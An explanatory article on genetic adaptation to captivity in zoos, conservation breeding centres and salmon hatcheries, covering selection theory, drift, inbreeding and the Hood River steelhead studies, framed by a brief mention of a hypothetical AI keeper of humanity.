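# Genetic adaptation to captivity, and whether a preserved humanity would change in the same way

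## Captive breeding and the basics of selection

Genetic adaptation to captivity is heritable change in a captive population that occurs because individuals with some gene variants leave more offspring there than individuals with others. The steelhead of the Hood River in Oregon are a well-studied case. Steelhead are rainbow trout that go to sea and return to rivers to breed. Hatchery staff bred young from wild parents, reared them for their first year and released them. According to *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026), such fish had 15% lower lifetime reproductive success than fish of wild origin when they bred in the river, but nearly twice the success of wild-origin fish when they bred in captivity. A year in a tank might explain some of the deficit in the river without any genetic change, and separating the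 two effects takes careful experiments.

The same process can act on any population when someone else controls its living conditions and reproduction. The keeper is whoever has that control, such as a zoo, a hatchery or, in a thought experiment, a superintelligent AI that keeps humanity alive.

### Zoos, breeding centres and hatcheries

Ex situ breeding means breeding a species outside its natural habitat, as zoos do. An animal born in a zoo usually spends its whole life in captivity, and often its parents and grandparents did too. For many species, a coordinator keeps a studbook, a pedigree of the animals in the breeding programme, and recommends which should mate and which should move to another zoo. Many programmes plan to return animals to the wild, but Christie and colleagues note that a good number release only a few animals in a few places, or are still waiting for habitat to recover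 or poaching to fall.

Conservation breeding centres work in much the same way, and their main purpose is rescue or release. In 2009 conservationists took two lizard species from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, into captivity as the wild populations collapsed. The last wild individuals were recorded in 2012, according to Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023) in *Extinct in the Wild*. Botanic gardens and seed banks do the equivalent job for plants.

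Salmon hatcheries, by contrast, keep fish captive for only their first months or first year. Most of the fish that Alaska's hatcheries released in 2024 were pink salmon (1 billion) and chum salmon (781 million) from eggs that staff had collected the year before, according to National Fisherman's *AK 2024 salmon hatchery catches values plummet*. After release, the fish face the same predators and hunger as wild fish. But captivity replaces the part of life in which most wild salmon die, and a hatchery that takes its broodstock (the adults it breeds from) from its own returning fish repeatedly puts the same family lines through captivity.

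The two kinds of programme also differ greatly in scale. According to Christie and colleagues, hatcheries release nearly 5.5 billion young salmon a year into the tributaries of the Pacific. National Fisherman's *NPAFC reports lowest odd year harvest of Pacific salmon*, a trade-press article from May 2026, gives the latest count as 4.8 billion for 2025, including about 2 billion from the United States, 1.6 billion from Russia and just over 1 billion from Japan.

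Dozens of species survive only in human care, and their populations are small. The Red List, the international register of extinction risk, listed 84 species as "Extinct in the Wild" when Smith and colleagues reviewed each one. They concluded that 72 species, 33 animals and 39 plants, were extinct in the wild in 2022. The Red List now has close to 90 species in the category, 41 of them animals. Smith and colleagues found population figures for 30 of the animal species, and half of those had fewer than 500 individuals.

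Many more species live both in the wild and in captivity, and zoos cannot take all that might need a place. Frankham (2007), in *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, cites estimates from the 1980s and 1990s that 2,000 to 3,000 species of land vertebrates may have to be bred in captivity to save them, and that zoos have room for about 500 animal species in total.

### Variation, fitness and drift

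The members of a population differ. Some steelhead grow faster than others, for example, and only some hide when a shadow passes over the water. These differences come partly from circumstances, such as how much a fish ate, and partly from genes, the stretches of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Genes exist in slightly different versions, or variants. Most traits like body size depend on a great many genes, each with a small effect.

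Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and environment, due to additive genetic differences. Additive effects sum across variants, so they carry over to the offspring whichever partner the parent has. Effects that depend on a particular combination of variants mostly disappear when reproduction breaks up the combination.

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is additive genetic variation, not how far genes determine the trait. Genes give a fish two eyes, yet the heritability of eye number is close to zero, because nearly all one-eyed fish lost the other eye by accident. Heritability also depends on the environment. Suppose that 30% of the variation in body length in a stream population is additive and that much of the rest comes from luck in finding food. If a hatchery feeds every fish the same pellets at the same hours,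 luck causes less variation, and the additive share goes up.

Fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves in a given environment. The Hood River fish, for example, had low fitness in the river but high fitness in the hatchery. Selection occurs when organisms with one version of a trait have higher fitness than organisms with another. If the trait is heritable, the next generation will differ from the last.

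Gene variants also become more or less common by luck, a process called genetic drift. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, and which animals breed depends partly on chance. These effects mostly average out in a population of a million, but in a herd of thirty, a variant can vanish because the three animals that carried it happened to leave no young.

The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. In the idealised population, the sexes are equal in number and family sizes differ only by chance. Real populations do not meet these conditions. If 5 males father all the young of 95 females, the standard formula (four times the product of the two numbers, divided by their sum) gives the 100 animals an effective size of only 19. A population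 loses on average 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic variation each generation, where Nₑ is the effective size, so a population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% per generation.

Smith and colleagues report that the effective size of threatened animal populations in captivity averages 26% of their actual size. They give 500 as the minimum effective size a closed population needs to avoid losing genetic diversity, which at that ratio would require more than 1,900 living animals. About 80% of the known populations of animals extinct in the wild are smaller than that.

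Drift also weakens selection, because in a small population chance outweighs slight differences in fitness and the variation on which selection acts is lost. Smith and colleagues therefore say that the risk of adaptation to captivity rises with population size and genetic diversity. A keeper who builds up a large, varied herd protects it against drift but also makes it better able to adapt to its enclosure.

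### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders have a simple formula for how far a trait will move in one generation:

R = h²S

R is the response, the change in the population's average trait value from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the parents' average trait value, weighted by how many offspring each has, minus the average for the whole population.

If half the fish in a captive stock are 18 cm long at one year of age and half are 22 cm, the average is 20 cm. If the larger fish leave three times as many offspring as the smaller ones, the average length of the parents, weighted by number of offspring, is (1 × 18 + 3 × 22) ÷ 4 = 21 cm, so S is 1 cm. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 cm, and the next generation, reared under the same conditions, will average 20.3 cm. The other 0.7 cm of the parents' advantage came from causes their offspring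 do not inherit, such as a place near the feeder.

Ten generations at this rate would add 3 cm. That projection is rough because h² and S both shift as the population changes. Selection removes some of the variation, and once nearly all the fish are large, size may no longer affect which ones breed. The equation also assumes that size itself raises breeding success. If a good feeding spot makes a fish both large and fertile, S will be positive but the next generation will hardly change.

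Frankham lists four factors that determine how much a population adapts to captivity: the intensity of selection, genetic diversity, effective population size and the number of generations. In the equation, intensity sets S and diversity contributes to h². Effective population size determines how long the diversity lasts, and each generation adds another R.

### Selection that nobody intends

In the example, S is above zero because large fish leave more young than small ones, whether or not anybody wanted large fish. The selection that produces genetic adaptation to captivity is usually called domestication selection, and keepers mostly do not intend it. They choose the food, space, medicine and daily routine, and those choices affect which animals leave offspring.

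In a hatchery, food falls on the surface of the water several times a day and there are few predators above it. A bold fish that rushes up gets more pellets and grows faster, while the same habit in a stream might get it eaten by a heron. A tank also holds far more fish per cubic metre than a river does, so infections spread easily, and a fish that copes badly with constant jostling feeds less. Christie and colleagues suggest that likely targets of selection in hatcheries include faster growth, tolerance of unfamiliar pathogens, and the ability to cope with high density and the aggression that comes with it. They add that researchers need to study more populations to establish which traits are under selection and what is driving it.

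Mating arrangements also affect selection. Hatchery staff take eggs and sperm from ripe adults and mix them by hand, so males need not fight for a place beside a female and females need not dig nests. Fish that would have failed at either task can therefore have young. In zoos, a coordinator recommends which animals should breed, but these recommendations often fail. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of North American programmes in which zoos carried out 57% of the recommended transfers and only 20% of the recommendations for particular animals to breed. Logistics must explain some of those failures. Where the animals themselves are unwilling to mate, any inherited readiness to mate with an assigned stranger in an unfamiliar pen will tend to spread.

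Fish with wild parents can differ genetically from wild fish after a single year in a hatchery. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs, and each of the young has its own mixture of the parents' variants. If the mixtures that suit a tank survive more often, the adults that return from the sea will carry a different sample of variants from the siblings that would have survived in the river. Christie and colleagues give high fecundity as one reason that salmon and their relatives adapt so quickly. They also mention the large effective size of many salmon populations and the amount of genetic variation in them.

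According to Frankham, Charles Darwin pointed out in 1868 that natural selection for tameness and other adaptations to captivity was inevitable, especially in domestication. Tameness means reduced fear of the keeper and less aggression towards them. Darwin was referring to tameness that offspring inherit, not the taming of one animal in its lifetime.

By the breeder's equation, a response is inevitable only if neither h² nor S is zero. S would be zero only if fearful and calm animals left equal numbers of young, but an animal that refuses food, hurts itself against the fence or abandons its litter whenever someone comes in is likely to leave fewer. So Darwin's claim should hold for any captive population that still has heritable differences in fearfulness, which probably includes almost every population recently taken from the wild.

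### Why the number of generations matters

The response to selection accumulates over generations, so how much a species changes in a century of captivity depends partly on its generation time. Frankham cites a 1986 estimate by the conservation biologist Michael Soulé and colleagues that many species may face 100 to 200 years in captivity before the human population falls and suitable habitat is available again. For an elephant, with roughly 25 years between generations, that is four to eight generations.

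A small bird goes through far more generations in the same time. In 1925 collectors took 17 Socorro doves from their Pacific island to a bird breeder in California, and the last sighting of the species in the wild was in 1972. Smith and colleagues estimate that the doves have spent nearly a century in captivity, or about 37 generations. Two centuries at the same pace would be about 75 generations. Over 37 generations, a population with an effective size of 50 would lose about 31% of its genetic variation to drift. Repeating the selection response from the fish example for 37 generations would add 11 cm to a 20 cm fish. This illustrates how much change selection can accumulate over time, but equally the risk of extrapolating the equation that far.

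Soulé and colleagues were forecasting human numbers, and some species have left captivity much sooner. The Phoenix Zoo began breeding the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in 1962, and conservationists released captive-bred animals in Oman twenty years later. In December 2026 the Red List moved the species from Vulnerable to Near Threatened, with more than 1,200 mature animals in the wild, as Nitnaware reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. However, Smith and colleagues count 41 species, 30 plants and 11 animals, that exist only in human care and that nobody has yet tried to return to the wild. Storing seed prevents new generations for as long as the seed stays viable, but dedicated seed banks report holding only 11 of the 39 plant species that are extinct in the wild.

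## What genetic adaptation to captivity is and how it is told apart from other changes

Genetic adaptation to captivity is heritable change caused by selection in captivity. A dove population will change over 37 generations in captivity even if it doesn't adapt. For example, a bird that is plump because its keeper feeds it well will not pass the plumpness on, so the plumpness is not genetic adaptation. A variant that makes birds calmer is heritable, but if it spread through a small flock by chance, its spread is not adaptation because selection did not cause it.

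Frankham treats genetic adaptation to captivity as natural selection in an environment that differs from the wild one. Williams and Hoffman (2009), in *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs*, also include artificial selection, such as a keeper deliberately breeding from the calmest animals. Harm in the wild is not part of either definition, so a population could in principle adapt to captivity without becoming less fit in the wild. Frankham concludes from work on turkeys, amphibians, plants, insects and many fish that traits favoured in captivity are overwhelmingly disadvantageous in nature, but that is a finding about those species.

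### Other genetic changes in captivity

Frankham lists four harmful genetic changes that can occur in captivity: loss of genetic diversity, inbreeding depression, accumulation of new, mildly harmful mutations, and adaptation to captivity. The first three are associated with small population size.

Losing genetic diversity does not necessarily lower any animal's fitness immediately. The population has fewer DNA variants, and later adapts less well when conditions change. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and in a small population drift lets some of them spread. These mutations should slowly lower fitness, without any offsetting gain in captivity.

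Inbreeding depression is the loss of fitness in the offspring of related parents. Most animals carry some harmful gene variants that do little damage as single copies, because the other copy of the gene works normally. Relatives often carry the same harmful variants, so their young are more likely to inherit two bad copies. These young should do worse than others both in captivity and in the wild. Frankham (1999), in *Quantitative genetics in conservation biology*, notes that inbreeding depression is generally greater in the wild, though the data are limited. Crossing an inbred line with an unrelated one should undo most of the loss in one generation, because the unrelated line supplies working copies.

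Inbreeding and adaptation are easy to confuse because both build up over time in a closed population. *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* reports that pairs of white-footed mice became more likely to breed over 18 generations and conceived sooner after pairing. The mice also became more inbred, so inbreeding could have been mistaken for the cause. At the end, the researchers removed the inbreeding by crossing their separate lines, and the improvements remained, so the cause was adaptation.

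Relaxed selection is harder to separate from adaptation. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, a study of delta smelt (a small Californian fish), defines it as the absence of selection pressures that operate in the wild, and notes that it can occur alongside domestication selection. If a hatchery keeps out herons, fry that would have frozen in the open when a heron landed now survive, but they do no better in the tank than fry that would have hidden. Over time the stock gets worse at avoiding herons without getting better at living in tanks.

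Relaxed selection alone would make captive-bred animals do worse than wild ones in the wild, but no better in captivity. If the population has adapted to captivity, they should do better than wild ones there. Blouin, Wrey and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout*, use this reasoning to favour adaptation over relaxed selection in steelhead, citing the success of the Hood River's hatchery-born fish as broodstock. A gain in captivity is evidence of adaptation, but relaxed selection may still explain some of the animals' poorer performance in the wild.

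### Differences without a change in the genes

Captive and wild animals can also differ because they grew up in different places. Blanding's turtle hatchlings, for example, turn darker in black tubs than in white ones (Sauve, Thompson and colleagues, 2025, *Using Fitness Surfaces to Better Link Conservation Breeding Programmes With Wild Population Recovery*). A keeper who saw only the dark turtles might mistake their color for a genetic difference. Differences caused by rearing should disappear when the offspring of both groups are raised together.

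A mother also affects her young in ways that don't depend on the genes she passes on. A hatchery female in good condition might lay eggs with more nutrients, and her fry might then outgrow others wherever they live. Raising the fry in shared tanks does not remove these maternal effects, because the difference was already in the egg.

Epigenetic inheritance involves chemical marks on DNA that alter how active a gene is without changing its sequence. If captivity changes these marks and parents pass them on, offspring can inherit a difference that selection did not cause. Christie and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the more common form, the environment acts at the same time on a mother, the young developing inside her, and the cells from which those young will later make eggs or sperm. These effects should look like maternal effects. True transgenerational inheritance, in which marks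 persist in descendants that never experienced the original conditions, may be rarer than biologists used to think.

The table lists the results expected under each explanation when researchers compare animals of captive descent with animals of wild descent in both settings.

| Explanation | Captive line in captivity | Captive line in the wild | What should remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
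| Adaptation to captivity | Better | Usually worse | Generations of selection in the wild |
| Relaxed selection | No better | Worse | Generations of selection in the wild |
| Inbreeding depression | Worse | Worse, often by more | A cross with an unrelated line |
| New harmful mutations | Slightly worse or the same | Worse | Selection, or partly a cross with another line |
| Rearing effects | Either | Either | Raising the offspring together |
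| Maternal effects | Either | Either | One or two generations of shared conditions |
| Epigenetic inheritance | Either | Either | Time, if the marks fade |

Comparing families can also help identify adaptation to captivity. If the variants that help in the tank also do harm in the river, families with many of them should do best in captivity and worst in the wild. A difference between two groups is weaker evidence of this trade-off, because one set of variants could cause the gain in captivity and an unrelated set the loss in the wild.

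### How the tests work

The simplest test is to raise both groups in the same environment, which biologists call a common-garden experiment. Blouin and colleagues bred steelhead families from two wild parents or two hatchery-born parents. They mixed equal numbers of fry from each family in hatchery tanks, put more fry from the same families in artificial streams, and later used DNA to match sampled fish to their parents. Testing them only in tanks could have shown just half of a trade-off. The hatchery families grew faster in the tanks and survived less well in the streams, but the predicted negative correlation among families was too weak to distinguish from zero.

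Raising the fry together rules out differences in their own rearing, but not the effects of their mothers' rearing, and some of the mothers had spent their first year in a hatchery. *Contribution of maternal effects to dietary selection in Mediterranean fruit flies* describes the usual laboratory remedy of raising the parents in a common garden too, or keeping the test populations on a standard diet for at least two generations. This takes weeks with flies, but each steelhead generation takes years, and two generations in a hatchery would add two rounds of domestication selection.

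Reciprocal crosses can separate the effect of the mothers' condition from that of additive genetic variants. The researcher pairs hatchery mothers with wild fathers and wild mothers with hatchery fathers, and also breeds pure hatchery and pure wild pairs. Both mixed crosses have the same share of hatchery ancestry and differ only in which parent supplied it. If the mothers' condition caused the difference between hatchery and wild young, the young of hatchery mothers should resemble one another whoever the father was, and the two mixed crosses should differ as much as the two pure ones. If additive variants caused it, both mixed crosses should fall about halfway between the pure ones.

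Christie and colleagues made 15 sets of these four crosses with steelhead from the Siletz River in Oregon and measured gene activity in 120 fry. Gene activity in the mixed crosses did fall between that of the two unmixed crosses. The check mattered because maternal effects can inflate the apparent rate of adaptation to captivity, according to a 2012 critique by Matos that the paper cites.

Even a clean result from such crosses leaves other explanations possible. Epigenetic marks that mothers and fathers transmit equally across generations would give the same halfway pattern as additive variants, so Christie and colleagues do not exclude them. The crosses also cannot show when selection occurred. If hatchery staff caught wild and hatchery fish at different points in the spawning season, the groups could differ genetically because of which adults were caught. Christie and colleagues think this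 is unlikely, partly because the date of return made no difference to gene activity in the Hood River fish. Finally, a fry's gene activity is only an indirect indication of how many offspring it will leave, so the crosses give more direct evidence that the difference is inherited than that it is adaptive.

Researchers can use pedigrees to measure fitness directly. They take DNA from adults returning to a river, identify their parents among the previous generation of spawners, and count each parent's surviving offspring. The fish live in the real river and sea, which artificial streams only imitate. But simply comparing hatchery-born with river-born spawners does not separate genetic differences from the effects of rearing. The 2014 review *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* describes a stronger design, in which both groups of spawners grew up in the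 same hatchery and differed only in the history of one parent. The group with a hatchery-born parent left fewer offspring in the river. The spawners' own rearing cannot explain that difference, but non-genetic effects passed on by the parent might.

In zoos, a statistical method called the animal model uses the pedigree in the studbook to estimate how much of the variation in breeding success is additive genetic variation. If half-siblings at different zoos have similar numbers of young, their shared genes are a likely reason. Some of these studies analyze fitness directly instead of individual traits. The additive genetic variance in relative fitness (an animal's offspring count divided by the population average) sets the rate at which selection raises average fitness (Bonnet 2022). A variance of 0.1 would mean a gain of 10% per generation.

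*Contemporary genetic adaptation in zoos and conservation breeding programs* applied this approach to 31 vertebrate populations and found widespread adaptive change, at rates comparable to those in wild populations. But zoo animals are adapting to a different environment, and a captive pedigree can't show how they would fare outside captivity. The estimates also need careful interpretation, because relatives often share a zoo, a diet and a vet, and husbandry tends to improve over the generations.

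### Rare variants that captivity makes useful

Frankham argues that most of the variants responsible for adaptation to captivity were rare, partly recessive and harmful in the wild. One copy of a partly recessive variant has less than half the effect of two copies.

In a wild population, mutation keeps producing harmful variants and selection keeps removing them. Selection acts slowly on variants that do little damage in single copies, so these persist at low frequency. Frankham holds that such variants account for most of the heritable variation in fitness in a settled wild population. Variants that work well in the wild are already common, so when captivity favours new traits, adaptation has to draw largely on the rare ones.

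Whether a gene variant is harmful depends on the environment. A variant that makes fry bold would be harmful in a stream, where boldness gets them eaten by herons, but useful in a hatchery, where it gets them more food pellets. Frankham's 1999 paper calls such a reversal a genotype-by-environment interaction, meaning that a variant's effect depends on where its carrier lives.

Some of Frankham's evidence concerns single genes. In captive screwworm flies, a rare variant that lowers the activity of one enzyme and impairs flight became more common. In captive olive fruit flies, a variant of another enzyme gene rose from 1% to about 40%. "Null" variants, which yield no working product, are rare in wild fish but more common in hatchery fish.

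Crosses between captive fruit fly populations provide a broader test. If each population adapted through rare variants, chance should have given them partly different ones, and flies from a cross would carry many of these variants as single copies. In the experiments that Frankham describes, populations with an effective size of 500 had been separate for about 50 generations. Crossing them lowered fitness in captivity but raised it in simulated wild conditions. Their inbreeding coefficient was only about 5%, too low for relief from inbreeding to explain the gain. Single copies of partly recessive variants would do less harm in the wild, as Frankham's account requires. The drop in captivity suggests that single copies also gave less benefit there, although Frankham says there is little evidence on how dominance works in captive conditions.

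A rare variant that spreads also carries neighbouring DNA with it, so diversity around it should fall faster than drift alone would cause. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. *Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites in Drosophila populations adapting to captivity* tested for sweeps in 23 captive fly populations, using eight markers in non-coding DNA. Frankham reports that seven of the eight lost diversity faster than expected from drift alone.

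The case is good for flies but weaker for steelhead. If a variant starts at 1% and its frequency relative to its alternative grows by 10% a generation, it needs about 44 generations to reach 40%. Even a variant that doubled its carriers' offspring would only rise from 1% to about 2% in one generation. Steelhead change measurably after one generation in a hatchery, which suggests small shifts in very many genes, or changes in variants that were already fairly common. Christie and colleagues also suggest that changes in a few genes that regulate others might be involved.

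### Fitness surfaces

Most traits depend on many genes, so it can be more practical to follow the trait itself. A fitness surface is a function that gives an organism's expected fitness in one environment from its trait values. With a single trait the surface is just a curve, and Sauve and colleagues use a bell-shaped one as their example:

W(z) = Wmax × exp(−(z − θ)² / (2ω²))

W(z) is the fitness of an individual with trait value z, and Wmax is the highest possible fitness. θ (theta) is the trait value at which fitness peaks. ω (omega) is the width of the curve, so when ω is large, an animal can be far from the optimum and still have high fitness.

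Suppose that fitness peaks at a one-year length of 18 cm in a river, with a width of 2 cm, and at 22 cm in a hatchery, with a width of 4 cm. An 18 cm fish would have 61% of the maximum fitness in the hatchery, while a 22 cm fish would have only 14% of the maximum in the river. If a stock's average length moved from 18 cm to 22 cm, the fish would look healthier to hatchery staff every year while their fitness in the river fell.

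The two curves also distinguish adaptation from relaxed selection. Captivity relaxes selection if it widens the curve and leaves the peak in place. Small and large fish then survive more often than in the river, but selection doesn't push the average in a new direction. If captivity moves the peak, selection pushes the average toward it, and the slope of the curve at the wild average measures how strongly. How far the population then moves also depends on heritability, as in the breeder's equation. Captivity can widen the curve and move the peak at the same time, as in the fish example.

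Sauve and colleagues propose that conservation programmes measure these curves for the same species in captivity and in the wild. Staff would record the same traits in both places, such as laying date in birds, along with a measure of fitness, such as the number of eggs, and, if possible, how the animals are related. The curves would show whether a change seen in captivity is likely to affect fitness. For example, breeding programmes for houbara bustards and eastern loggerhead shrikes have recorded changes in traits over generations, but nobody yet knows whether those changes affect fitness in either setting.

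The idea is sensible, but few people have measured such curves for conservation purposes, and the practical obstacles are large. The peak in the wild may move from year to year. Animals may change after release, so that the most active one in the enclosure becomes the least active outside. A programme that measures one trait and overlooks another could release animals that look ideal and still fail. A curve based on survival alone can also be misleading. Desert tortoises moved to a new site survived about as well as the residents but reproduced much less. For species with only a few dozen animals left, there may never be enough data to measure a curve.

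### Adaptation over many generations

The breeder's equation covers a single generation. Frankham extends it to the total change after t generations, and Williams and Hoffman use the same formula:

GAₜ ≈ Sh² × (1 + q + q² + … + qᵗ⁻¹), where q = 1 − 1/(2Nₑ)

GAₜ is the cumulative genetic change in reproductive fitness in captivity after t generations. S is the selection differential and h² is the heritability of reproductive fitness, so Sh² is the response in the first generation. Nₑ is the effective population size, which *Rapid loss of genetic variation in large captive populations* estimated at 185 to 253 in captive fly populations of about 5,000. q is the share of genetic variation that remains after one generation of drift. The second generation's response is therefore q times the first, the third's is q² times the first, and the formula adds these responses together.

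The same factor governs inbreeding. Frankham (2005), in *Genetics and extinction*, gives the relation for a closed population with random mating:

1 − F = qᵗ

F is the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in the founders.

Two hypothetical captive populations have effective sizes of 25 and 500. If selection raises fitness in captivity by 3% of its starting value in the first generation, Sh² is 0.03. The value of q is 0.98 for the small population and 0.999 for the large one.

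| | Nₑ = 25 | Nₑ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation after 5 generations | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Inbreeding coefficient after 5 generations | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Adaptation after 50 generations | 95% | 146% |
| Inbreeding coefficient after 50 generations | 64% | 5% |

Over 50 generations, the large population avoids nearly all the inbreeding but adapts to captivity 50% more than the small one, so no population size minimises both inbreeding and adaptation. Over five generations, the extra adaptation is trivial, but the difference in inbreeding is already large. These figures suggest that a short programme should keep its population as large as it can, and that the trade-off becomes serious only for species that stay in captivity for dozens of generations.

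Experiments support parts of the formula. It implies that a population with an inbreeding coefficient of 0.59 has 41% of its original genetic variation left and should adapt about 41% as much as an outbred one. Frankham reports that outbred flies adapted about twice as much as flies inbred to that degree, close to the predicted 2.4 times.

The formula is less accurate over long periods in large populations because it accounts for the variation lost through drift but not the variation lost through selection as favoured variants become common. In *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, large fly populations reached 3.33 times their initial captive fitness after 87 generations, and their gains slowed over that time. Frankham gives the early rate as 9% per generation, which would have brought them to nearly nine times their initial fitness if it had stayed constant. The formula also leaves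 out inbreeding depression, which can cancel a small population's gains even in captivity.

*Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* found both inbreeding and adaptation to captivity in 23 fly populations, which had effective sizes from 25 to 500 and were followed for 50 generations. In captivity, inbreeding lowered fitness in the small populations, while some of the large ones adapted and became fitter. When the researchers moved all the populations to simulated wild conditions, fitness was 64% to 86% below that of the controls, and the largest and smallest populations did worst. The populations with an effective size of 500 had almost no inbreeding, but Frankham puts their fitness in the simulated wild at only 14% of the wild population's.

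Only two of the 23 populations had an effective size of 500, and the "wild" was a crowded, competitive laboratory environment. Frankham attributes the decline of the large populations to genetic adaptation, but relaxed selection may well have contributed, since their gains in captivity were modest and their losses outside it were severe. A keeper who chose flies for release by their health in captivity, or by their low inbreeding, would have picked some of the worst candidates. Frankham therefore suggests splitting a captive species into several small populations and crossing them later, so that the species as a whole keeps its variation even though each population loses some.

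## Hatchery salmon and steelhead

The fly experiments only simulated wild conditions, whereas hatchery steelhead return to a real river. On the Hood River, biologists could count how many offspring each fish left. The Powerdale Dam blocked the river near its mouth, so returning steelhead had to pass through a trap to reach the spawning grounds. The Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife took scales and a piece of fin from each fish, then released it above the dam.

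*Hatchery Stocking for Restoring Wild Populations* (Araki, 2008) summarizes the first studies that used these samples. The studies covered nearly every steelhead that returned over 16 years, more than 15,000 fish. The researchers used eight highly variable stretches of DNA to match returning adults to parents that had passed the dam years earlier. Hatchery staff clip a small fin from every fish they release, so the researchers knew which parents had grown up in the hatchery.

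The relative reproductive success of hatchery fish, or relative success for short, is the average number of returning offspring per hatchery fish divided by the average per wild fish of the same year. A value of 0.5 means that hatchery fish leave, on average, half as many returning offspring as wild fish.

### Successive generations on the Hood River

For decades, managers stocked the Hood River with steelhead from elsewhere, whose ancestors had spent about ten generations in hatcheries. These fish had a relative success of 0.08 in the winter run and 0.33 in the summer run, separate populations that enter the river in different seasons. These low figures are hard to interpret, because fish whose ancestors came from another river may do badly there for reasons unrelated to captivity.

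In 1991 managers began a new programme for the winter run that bred from wild Hood River fish. In early results, from fish that returned from 1995 to 1997, the new hatchery fish did not differ from wild fish by a statistically significant amount. Oregon State University announced that such fish were about as successful as wild steelhead and could boost native populations without obvious genetic harm, at least for one generation.

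With three more years of returns, relative success over 1995 to 2000 was 0.85, and chance was no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. That figure may be too high. Anglers could take hatchery fish above the dam in the early years, and the researchers corrected for this by assuming that anglers took only hatchery fish. *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild* gives a figure of 0.74 without the correction and puts the true value between the two.

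Meanwhile, hatchery staff had also begun to breed returning hatchery fish, pairing each with a wild partner. The young from these pairs grew up in the same hatchery, at the same time, as young with two wild parents. When both groups spawned in the river, the fish with one hatchery-born parent left only 55% as many returning offspring as the hatchery fish with two wild parents, and 38% as many as wild fish. Because the two hatchery groups were raised together, their own rearing cannot explain the difference between them.

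Araki, Cooper and Blouin published this comparison in *Science* in 2007, along with an estimate that steelhead lose about 40% of their reproductive success for each generation in captivity. The estimate does not come from the Hood River alone. The researchers plotted relative success against the number of generations in a hatchery, added results from four other studies (two of steelhead, one of Atlantic salmon and one of brown trout), and fitted a curve:

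relative success = e^(−0.375t), where t is the number of generations in the hatchery

Araki describes this as a decline of 37.5% per generation, but a curve with that exponent falls by 31%, because e^(−0.375) is 0.69. Both figures are very large for a programme in which nobody was trying to change the fish.

A constant rate of loss fits the data poorly. The Hood River fish lost about 15% in the first generation and more than half of the remainder in the second, although only one of their parents had been through the hatchery. Ten generations at a constant 31% or 37.5% would leave 2% or 1% of wild success, but even the imported winter-run stock had 8%. The comparison between fish that shared a hatchery is much better evidence than the curve.

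### Better in the hatchery, worse in the river

Almost any kind of damage could cause a deficit in the river. In 2012, Christie, Marine, French and Blouin published evidence for adaptation in *Genetic adaptation to captivity can occur in a single generation*. They genotyped 12,700 steelhead from the same dam and compared wild fish with first-generation hatchery fish, which are born in the hatchery to two wild parents. Staff had spawned both groups in the hatchery under the same conditions. The hatchery-born fish had nearly twice as many offspring return from the sea as adults as the wild fish did.

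This measure of success in captivity also depends on survival at sea. The young spent a year in the hatchery and then, on average, about three at sea, where most of them died. A parent scored well if its young coped with the hatchery and left it fit enough to survive the ocean.

Among the wild broodstock, some parents had many hatchery-reared offspring return, and others had few. Hatchery fish with five or more returning siblings averaged 0.62 returning offspring when they spawned in the river, while those with fewer than five averaged 2.05. The wild parents that were most successful in captivity therefore produced young that reproduced less successfully in the wild, as expected if there is a trade-off between the two environments.

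Neither inbreeding nor relaxed selection explains the gain in the hatchery. Inbreeding might still add to the deficit in the river, since a fish with many returning siblings is more likely to mate with one by accident. But Araki puts the effective population size of the river's steelhead at roughly 1,000 to 1,500 per generation, so most spawners should have had plenty of unrelated partners. Araki also thinks new harmful mutations build up too slowly under relaxed selection to explain such a rapid decline, though they could matter over a long period of stocking.

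The gain is so large that genes alone may not explain it. A doubling in one generation would require an additive genetic variance in relative fitness of about 1. A variance that high is conceivable in salmon, because most fish leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many.

Matos's point about maternal effects is therefore a serious objection to the twofold figure, since some of the advantage of hatchery-born mothers might come from their eggs rather than from the variants they pass on. The objection applies less to the comparison among wild parents, because none of those mothers had grown up in a hatchery. A wild mother in unusually good condition might well have more young return, but there is no obvious reason for those young to breed so badly in the river. Even if maternal effects accounted for much of the twofold gain, the trade-off would still need explaining.

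### What the hatchery might select for

The 2012 results do not identify the traits involved, but Blouin and colleagues propose that the main one is fast growth under hatchery conditions. Wild steelhead typically spend two years in fresh water before they migrate, but hatcheries usually release their fish after one. Fish that are larger at release are more likely to survive at sea, so a young steelhead that grows quickly on pellets in a crowded tank is more likely to return and breed. Many of the deaths that cause this selection happen in the ocean, although hatchery conditions determine which fish are large.

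Its offspring then hatch in a stream, where boldness or a metabolism suited to rich food may get them killed.

The team tested the idea with steelhead from the Wilson River, also in Oregon. After five and a half months of feeding in tanks, families with two hatchery-born parents averaged 127.6 mm in length, compared with 123.6 mm for families with two wild parents. On a low-fat version of the feed, the averages were 124.7 mm and 119.7 mm. In the artificial streams, 5 to 36 of each family's 120 fry survived until autumn, and the wild families had more survivors on average.

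Both results are in the predicted direction, but a 3% to 4% difference in length is small. Such a difference seems unlikely to double the number of returning offspring unless survival at sea depends very steeply on size, so other traits probably contribute. The streams were also milder than the wild. They were about 55 metres long and had no large predators in the water, although kingfishers regularly got under the netting. The researchers lost the records linking each fish in the streams to its size, so they could compare the families' survival there but not their growth.

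A low-fat diet did not seem to be a remedy. Fish on it were slightly smaller, but the families differed from one another as much as before. Family membership accounted for a quarter of the variation in length, which leaves plenty of room for selection on either diet.

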